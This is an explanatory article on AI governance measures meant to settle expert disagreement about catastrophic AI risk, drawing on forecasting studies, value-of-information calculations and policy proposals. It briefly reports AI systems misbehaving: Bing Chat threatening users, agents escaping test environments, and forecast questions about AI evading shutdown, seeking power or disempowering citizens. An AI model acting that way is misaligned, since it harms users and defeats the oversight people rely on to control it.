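# Governance measures designed to resolve disagreements about AI risk

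## The dispute over AI risk and the case for policy that gathers evidence

Governance measures designed to resolve disagreements about AI risk are laws, reporting duties and research programmes meant mainly to find out how dangerous AI is. Such evidence-seeking policies require someone to produce information that lawmakers can use to decide whether to restrict anything, whereas ordinary safety rules restrict what companies may build or sell because lawmakers believe they already understand the hazard. Calls for evidence-based AI policy increased in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

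The disagreement behind these proposals is about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of civilisation. A study by the Forecasting Research Institute included one group of participants who were concerned about AI and another who were sceptical of the danger. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Even a 0.12% chance of losing civilisation is serious, but a government that accepted that estimate would set different priorities from one that accepted 20%.

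Four measures recur in proposals for gathering evidence. They apply mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under required testing, developers must run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Under incident reporting, developers or operators must tell an authority when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Under disclosure of computing power, developers must report how much computation they use, especially training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under staged release, developers first release a model to few users or with limited functions, then widen access as evidence comes in.

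### The evidence dilemma

The problem that these measures address is usually called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and may find them hard to remove. Those who wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and if capabilities jump suddenly they may lose the chance to reduce the harm at all. The term comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that the nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took an earlier edition's description of the dilemma as a starting point for its advice to Governor Newsom.

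Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that regulation tends to freeze categories that the technology soon outgrows. For example, a law that divides decisions into "fully automated" and "not fully automated" gives nobody a reason to develop intermediate kinds of human oversight. Waiting can also do harm, which Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with the history of the internet. Researchers were documenting computer crime and weak security in the 1970s, while the network still served a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but did not change the network's architecture, and by the time the internet was a commercial system, its basic security flaws were too deeply embedded to remove.

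The dilemma does not apply equally to every AI risk. By 2025, there was established evidence of harm from scams, biased outputs and sexual imagery made without consent. For biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of human control over AI systems, the evidence was partial but growing, and Bommasani and colleagues found that experts disagreed about what it meant. Some thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought harm on a societal scale was possible within months. In *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026), Moon reported that a United Nations panel had found policymakers struggling to match the pace of AI development. According to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments have intensified the discussion.

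The gravest risks pose a further difficulty because the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself. An essay from the SB 1047 debate in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that nobody wants to get evidence that way. Useful evidence therefore has to come indirectly from tests, near misses, trends and trials, and people have to agree to some extent on what those indicate.

### Rules that produce evidence

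One response to the dilemma is to deny that missing evidence is always a reason to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, so a legislature that waits for more evidence lets the companies it would regulate partly control what it learns. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so explicit bias in a chatbot's answers gets more attention than subtle bias. And past success reveals little about a new kind of failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

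They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules are how a government would improve that understanding.

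Casper and colleagues derive 15 policy objectives from this argument. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register frontier models, describe each model's scale and intended behaviour, assess its risks internally, commission an independent assessment, and publish plans for reducing the risks. They would also monitor models after release, report serious incidents, and document their security measures, shutdown procedures and use of computing power. The public would see redacted versions of these documents and the authorities full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are to label AI-generated content and protect whistleblowers. In February 2025 the three authors scored Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US against these objectives. Only the EU had enacted a full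 incident-reporting duty, and none fully required developers to disclose their use of computing power. California has since passed its own incident-reporting law.

Documentation is stressed because corporate lawyers commonly advise companies against writing dangers down, since an engineer's worried email can decide a later lawsuit. Without a duty to document, a company that investigates its own risks candidly takes on more legal risk than one that does not look. A duty that covers every developer removes much of that disadvantage.

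Critics might object that the burden is too great. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding measures, including risk assessments and staged deployment. Critics might also object that reports will become a pretext for heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if the information persuades a democratic society to regulate, it was worth having. That is a fair answer in principle, but it concedes that reporting could lead to heavier regulation, which is what a wary company cares about. Their claim that process rules have little downside also fits some measures better than others. Registering a model requires some paperwork, whereas a compulsory staged release delays a product and restricts who can use it, which makes it at least partly a substantive rule by their own definition.

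Bommasani and colleagues arrive at much the same measures from a different concern. They want evidence to shape policy and policy to generate evidence, so that each improves the other over time. They recommend public disclosure of safety practices, independent evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, whistleblower protection, and reporting of harms after release. They count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They want officials to look at marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other existing tools already make possible.

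In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. The California report is much more specific than that article. The two groups now disagree mostly about how much proof a restriction needs, and they want nearly the same rules for producing information.

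### The tobacco precedent

Casper and colleagues use historical examples to argue against waiting for more evidence before regulating AI. They quote a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress on smoking in 1965: "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." They print this beside a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, remove the identifying words, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart. They also describe a "deny and delay" playbook in which an industry facing regulation pays for friendly research, publicises every disagreement among scientists and asks for more study.

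The playbook worked well for tobacco companies. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. That same year, Bommasani and colleagues report, manufacturers were funding public statements that emphasized uncertainty, while their own private research confirmed the harm. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. The first regulation, in 1966, required one line on the packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which the companies had lobbied for in preference to anything stronger. Only litigation made their internal documents public, and it ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

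The case's strongest support for evidence-seeking policy is that a disclosure duty in 1954 would have made the companies' own findings public decades earlier. But evidence alone did not change official decisions while a well-funded opponent was disputing it. Good independent evidence was already public in 1954, and it still took twelve years to get a one-sentence warning.

The parallel with AI is also loose because epidemiologists could count smokers' deaths, whereas the AI dispute is largely about events that have not occurred. Climate change is closer in this respect, since the early evidence there was also prediction. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute forecast that carbon dioxide concentrations could rise 25% by 2000, with melting ice caps among the possible results, and the industry went on emphasising uncertainty in public. But Bommasani and colleagues do not assume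 that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and point out that many have published safety frameworks with thresholds for action. A resemblance in wording proves little in any case, because a request for more evidence can be a stalling tactic but can also be correct.

Transformer suggests telling the difference by asking whoever wants more evidence to name the finding that would make them act. The same essay recommends "if-then commitments", in which a company or government agrees in advance to have a given protection in place if a model shows a given dangerous capability. People who disagree about whether the capability will appear can still sign up, because sceptics expect the condition never to be met. The hard part, as the essay acknowledges, is writing conditions that are specific enough to test and that track the danger.

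### Whether more evidence would bring agreement

Narayanan and Kapoor are on the sceptical side of the dispute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions in control of it. Even so, they make reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy. They want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. They also propose judging every AI policy partly by its effect on what society can learn. For example, openly published models help outside researchers study risks, while keeping models on a company's servers makes misuse easier to monitor. Existing data are poor; the AI Incident Database, for instance, draws on news reports, so it records only what journalists found newsworthy.

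Yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the data to end the argument. They describe each side as holding a worldview, a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and habits of interpretation, and consider these differences "unlikely to be empirically resolved". Their essay includes an example in which nobody disputed the numbers. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, which many people took as proof of extraordinarily fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the same study put this use at between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and concluded that adoption might well be slower than it had been for the personal computer.

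They argue that if agreement is unlikely, governments should prefer measures that help whichever side is right, such as disclosure requirements, incident reporting and protection for researchers. In their view, limits on who may build or possess powerful models don't meet this standard, because such limits might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

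In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat a government measure as more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Licensing requirements and bans on openly published models rank high on this scale. A rumoured US order on voluntary testing before release ranks low, and they think such testing, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also observe that people on both sides already support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, yet the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on any of them. Disagreement about catastrophe cannot fully explain this inaction, which they blame on the federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking.

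The camps have moved somewhat closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that treats AI as transformative and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but holds that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. One of its first projects examines whether AI is close to automating AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume and on which the two sides differ greatly. The group plans to give AI agents long, open-ended research tasks at regular intervals. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Sceptics who commit to repeating such a test as models improve have at least agreed to look at results that might be unwelcome to them.

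### What a test is worth to a decision

The case so far for gathering evidence rests on the assumption that evidence is worth having. Decision analysts can quantify that worth as the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after seeing a result than by making the best choice now. Information that could not change the choice has no value in this sense.

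Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units and fully prevents a loss of 100. Without further information, it makes sense to buy the safeguard only if the chance of the danger is above 10%. Now suppose there is a test that detects the danger 80% of the time when it is real and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not.

Someone who puts the danger at 5% expects it to be real in 50 of 1,000 such situations. Without the test, this person skips the safeguard and suffers 50 losses of 100, an average of 5 per situation. With the test, there are 40 true alarms, and 95 false ones from the other 950 situations. Buying the safeguard after each of these 135 alarms costs 1,350, and the 10 missed dangers add losses of 1,000. The average falls to 2.35, so the test is worth 2.65 per situation.

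For any prior probability of danger *p*, the expected cost of following the test is 10 × (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) + 100 × 0.2*p*, which simplifies to 1 + 27*p*. Without the test, the two options cost 10 and 100*p*. The value of the test is the difference between the lower of those two costs and 1 + 27*p*. If 1 + 27*p* is not the lowest of the three, the value is zero, because a sensible person would ignore the result.

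| Prior chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without it | Chance after an alarm | Chance after an all-clear | Expected cost with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | No safeguard | 0.12 | 0.95% | 0.03% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5% | No safeguard | 5 | 30% | 1.2% | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 20% | Safeguard | 10 | 67% | 5.3% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | Safeguard | 10 | 89% | 18% | 10 | 0 |

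The people at 5% and 20% both want the test, for opposite reasons. The person at 5% would spend the 10 units on the safeguard only after an alarm, while the person at 20% would spend them unless the test gave an all-clear. If the test cost 3 units, only the person at 20% would pay for it. For someone at 50%, an all-clear lowers the estimate only to 18%, which is still above the 10% line, so they keep the safeguard. For someone at 0.12%, an alarm raises the estimate to just under 1%, so the safeguard is still not worth its cost. With these figures, the test has value only to people whose prior lies between about 1.4% and 33%.

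The typical concerned forecaster, who puts the risk at 20%, would therefore value the test at 3.6, while the typical sceptic, who puts it at 0.12%, would value the same test at nothing. A sceptic who declines to pay for the test is not necessarily stalling. Its result would affect the sceptic's decision only if it gave false alarms less than about 0.9% of the time or if the safeguard were much cheaper. If the safeguard cost 0.5, for example, an alarm would be enough to persuade the sceptic to buy it.

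People can also make good decisions without agreeing about the risk. Before the test, the person at 5% and the person at 20% disagree about whether to buy the safeguard. After an alarm both buy it, and after an all-clear both go without, although they still disagree about the probability. The pair at 20% and 0.12% will agree on what to do after an all-clear but disagree after an alarm, which moves them to 67% and 0.95%. The gap between them more than triples in percentage points, but the ratio of their odds stays at about 208 to 1 because the alarm multiplies each person's odds by eight.

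The example assumes that everyone accepts the same error rates, which makes agreement easier. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the prior itself, because they consider probabilities of AI catastrophe to be personal judgements that aren't based on a reference class of similar events. People who are willing to state a prior may still disagree about the test. They may doubt that a laboratory task measures anything that matters outside the laboratory, or distrust the company that ran the test. If the sceptic believes that the test gives a false alarm half the time, the alarm that raises the concerned forecaster's estimate from 20% to 67% raises the sceptic's from 0.12% to 0.19%.

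## What findings would change experts' minds

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% come from a study the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which it also asked both sides which findings would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

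Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for these concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

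The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question, and concentrated on those that would resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

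By the end, the median sceptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Outside events explain much of this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response as their reason.

### Why two months of argument changed so little

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments. The hours participants spent on the project count against this, as does a final survey in which each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, so Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against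 this explanation moderate.

No single question about events by 2030 accounted for more than about 5–10% of the groups' disagreement about the risk, so agreeing on any one of those events would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. Much can happen between 2030 and 2100, and a sceptic who accepts an alarming result in 2029 can still expect people to deal with it.

Different expectations about the long run explained more of the disagreement. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Asked about a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population and a collapse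 in human well-being, the concerned group put the chance of at least one in the next thousand years at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries.

The last explanation was a difference in worldview that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that this difference might reflect the positions more than the people who hold them, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory.

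### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by value of information. In the safeguard example, that meant the loss a test could be expected to prevent. Here it means how much a person expects an answer to change their forecast, whether or not the change would affect any decision.

The expert supplies three numbers: their current forecast of catastrophe, the chance that the crux comes true, and their forecast if it does. These numbers determine their forecast if the crux does not come true, because their current forecast must equal the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances. If the expert expects their forecast to rise on average, their current forecast should already be higher.

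The size of each change is its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a change from *p* to *q* it is

*q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The measure is how much more accurate a person who now believes *q* expects *q* to be than *p*. Accuracy here is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and the unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2. The measure gives more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than a linear scale would.

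Suppose someone forecasts 20%, gives a crux a 25% chance of coming true, and would raise their forecast to 35% if it did. They must then lower it to 15% if it did not, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. The formula gives 0.088 bits for the rise and 0.012 bits for the fall. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.25 × 0.088 + 0.75 × 0.012 = 0.031 bits.

The most this person could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen, which would provide 0.72 bits of information, the entropy of a 20% forecast. The crux provides about 4.3% of that maximum. The raw scores that Rosenberg and colleagues published are consistent with base-10 logarithms, which would give this crux a score of 0.0093, but the percentage is the same in any base.

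Percentages also make the two groups easier to compare, because sceptics' raw scores are bound to be tiny, however open-minded they are. Someone who gives a probability of 25% has 0.81 bits to learn, whereas someone at 0.1% is already almost sure of the answer and has only 0.011 bits to learn. If the second person's beliefs are consistent, they cannot expect more than a 10% chance of their probability ever rising above 1%.

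### What each side wants to know

The table gives the leading cruxes of each group, with two policy questions for comparison. The first two columns of figures show the answer's value to the median member of each group, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows how much of the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant the answer is expected to remove, for the median pair. A negative figure means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

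| Event by 2030 | Worth to sceptics | Worth to the concerned | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% | 0% |
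| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.04% | 0.38% | 2.01% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk forecasts | 0% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 0% | 0% | −0.03% |
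| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 0.01% | 0.40% | −7.10% |

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. METR is an organisation that tests whether frontier models could pose catastrophic risks.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple deference. A superforecaster who learns that other superforecasters have become worried can infer that something persuasive has happened, even without knowing what. The same inference does not work from one group to the other, and the median sceptic considered a change of mind among alignment researchers uninformative.

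The groups otherwise wanted different evidence. Sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone and that AI would seek power, so they wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of power-seeking. The concerned group wanted to know whether alignment was solvable. Progress on either group's questions would do little to persuade the other.

The scores look low partly because each is a median for a whole group, whose members had different doubts. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. For a sceptic whose forecast is 1%, a score of 9.53% is roughly equivalent to a question with a 20% chance of a yes answer, where yes would raise the forecast to 3.4% and no would lower it to 0.4%.

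### Which answers would narrow the gap

Two people can both learn a lot from a finding without coming any closer to agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated a value of discrimination for each question, which is how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. They measured disagreement by adding the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two forecasts in both directions. This sum equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

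Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, the METR question was the strongest source of expected agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, more than any other question. The median pair on the one-hour version was a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake, at 0.20%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Disagreement in bits |
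|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 1.64 |
| Dangerous capabilities found | 0.22% | 30.5% | 2.31 |
| Not found by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 1.33 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The method uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise, which gives 22.17%. The expected disagreement afterwards is then 0.2217 × 2.31 + 0.7783 × 1.33 = 1.55 bits, a fall of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage directly to the gap, which shrinks it from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, whereas a weighted average of the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the best question they found would narrow the gap by about one point.

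If METR did find the capabilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. They would move closer only if years passed without the finding and Yael became less worried. The expected change in their disagreement also depends on whose probability of the finding is used. With Blake's 15%, expected disagreement falls by about 10%. With Yael's 31.5%, it does not fall at all, because Yael's current view already accounts for the chance of reassuring news. On average, the two would therefore move closer only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding.

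A positive finding would matter more to the median sceptic than it did to Blake. It would raise the sceptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought a positive finding had only a 1% chance of occurring.

The Forecasting Research Institute points out a general reason why no question did much better. If a single near-term question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several findings together might do more, but the study could not estimate how much more because nobody forecast what they would think if two or more cruxes came true at once.

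### What the scores say about policy

The question of whether the US government would pass a law requiring testing scored zero for the median person in both groups. Such a law could pass without anyone learning what the tests found. The METR question, which was about a test result, was the best in the study at narrowing disagreement. Together, the two scores suggest that a testing requirement alone would persuade nobody, while certain test results might persuade some people.

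The same caution applies to the package of twelve policies. If the US adopted at least four of them, every concerned participant would become less worried, but the median sceptic's level of worry would not change. The concerned group put the chance of this happening at 65%, while the sceptics put it at 15%. On a compromise between those estimates, the US would most likely adopt fewer than four, which would make the concerned group more worried and widen the gap between the groups. These forecasts account for a policy as a sign of how seriously society is taking AI, or as protection against it, but not for anything the policy might reveal about the risk.

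Participants in the study were not asked directly which policy would most reduce their disagreement. To answer, they would have had to predict what each policy would uncover and how each side would interpret it, and they found even the simpler questions they were asked hard.

The participants' answers were not very stable. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating AI disasters. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, it was 17%, which was lower than their starting estimate. A one-hour question about adopting five of the twelve policies reduced disagreement by 0.05%, while a ten-minute question about adopting four increased it by 7.10%. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their eleven sceptics to see how much the question rankings depended on chance,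 and most of the order below the top questions looked like noise.

People may also misjudge what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some lowered them during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. Researchers later avoided this problem by asking for forecasts before and after people saw the results of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices.

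### Looking for better questions

The weak scores might mean only that the participants had not thought of the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The interviewee then named an event, at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030, that would greatly change that probability. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee named another for a later date, continuing to a maximum of three. These events formed a small tree of warning signs.

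The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the danger, rated a selection of them. Seven also rated ten popular AI questions from public forecasting platforms. On average, the interview questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same year (*p* = 0.025). Those for 2050–2070 were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

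The interview questions scored nine times as high as the platform questions, but their scores were still low. The seven for 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum. The comparison also makes the method look better than it is, because platform users choose questions that interest them and usually aren't trying to learn about extinction. There were few raters, and they made difficult judgements about unlikely events, some in a minute or less. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that the process took a lot of work.

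The content of the best questions may be more useful than the ratio. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about a 2050 scenario in which AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. The next, at 3.55%, was about "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, which would include an AI system freezing assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A separate group of eleven concerned experts also found the disempowerment question informative, though they found questions about alignment more informative.

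McCaslin and colleagues infer that governments which mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals. Their results are less clear-cut, because the third-ranked question among the sceptical raters, at 1.68%, was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would keep doubling every two years until 2030. But concrete harm was one of the few subjects that interested both sides, which is a point in favour of systematic incident reporting.

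### How people can read the same evidence and still disagree

In textbook Bayesian learning, people who start with very different beliefs end up agreeing if they see enough evidence and agree on what each result would mean. Suppose everyone accepts that a certain test raises an alarm for 60% of AI models if AI is dangerous and for 40% if it is not. After thousands of tests, the share of alarms will settle close to one of those figures. Everyone who had given both possibilities some chance will then reach the same conclusion.

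Now suppose that nobody knows how often the test would raise an alarm if AI is dangerous, or how often if it is safe. Anna and Ben both put the danger at 20%, and after thousands of tests they agree that the alarm rate is 60%. Anna thinks a rate that high is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Her odds of danger rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so her forecast becomes 50%. Ben thinks the test is so crude that a 60% rate is equally likely either way, so he stays at 20%. They now differ by 30 points, although they started with the same forecast and agree on the test results. More tests would measure the alarm rate more precisely but would give neither of them a reason to change their forecast further.

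The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2016 that even very slight uncertainty about how evidence relates to the truth can leave people with substantially different beliefs after they have seen unlimited evidence.

The organisers of the adversarial collaboration asked participants how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said they would become more worried about AI, eight said they would become less worried, and four said their views would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. The concerned and sceptical groups each included people who would move in either direction. The concerned group split similarly on the METR question, with some members saying that catching dangerous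 capabilities in a test would reassure them because it would mean that evaluations worked.

A law that produced more results from the same test would not help Anna and Ben. They need evidence about the test itself, for example whether the models that set off alarms later caused more trouble than the others. They could also agree before the next round on what a given alarm rate would mean, which is the purpose of an adversarial collaboration and of the if-then commitments proposed during the debate over SB 1047. This would stop each side from choosing an interpretation after seeing the result, though the agreed interpretation could still be wrong.

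### What a single probability leaves out

All these scores start from a single probability of catastrophe, and that format may cause some of the apparent disagreement. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a probability mixes uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger source for AI.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know only that between one and four of the six sides have a star, though you might estimate the chance of rolling one at 1/3 from the sides you have seen. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour, and the 4/6 Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against. The difference between them is ignorance.

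Applied to AI, this gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The concerned group's initial forecast of 0.25 could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which would mean claiming strong evidence against a catastrophe and no ignorance. It could also stand for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which has the same one-to-three balance of evidence but with almost total ignorance. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

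The extra questions would take little effort, and they could show whether two people who give different numbers are relying on different evidence or on different guesses about what nobody knows. Several participants in the adversarial collaboration described their forecasts as rough or speculative, which a percentage alone doesn't show. But someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard still has to weigh its cost against an expected loss, and a range from 0.001 to 0.997 is not much help with that. The value of information also captures part of what Lohn wants, because a person whose forecast rests on almost no evidence should expect good evidence to change it a lot, and their answers about cruxes should show that.

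### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2022

One way to choose between the sides would be to see whose forecasts have come true. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The median AI expert there put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute scored the 169 participants on them. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. For instance, superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

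The scores therefore give no strong reason to prefer either group's long-run view. Both groups in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century, yet their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The error the groups shared therefore does little to favour the concerned side, even though fast progress is part of its case.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public regularly since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to the effect of electricity and level 9 to that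 of agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further.

Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than the experts do. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

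Superforecasters are also at least as concerned as experts about near-term harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next survey wave, from May and June, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

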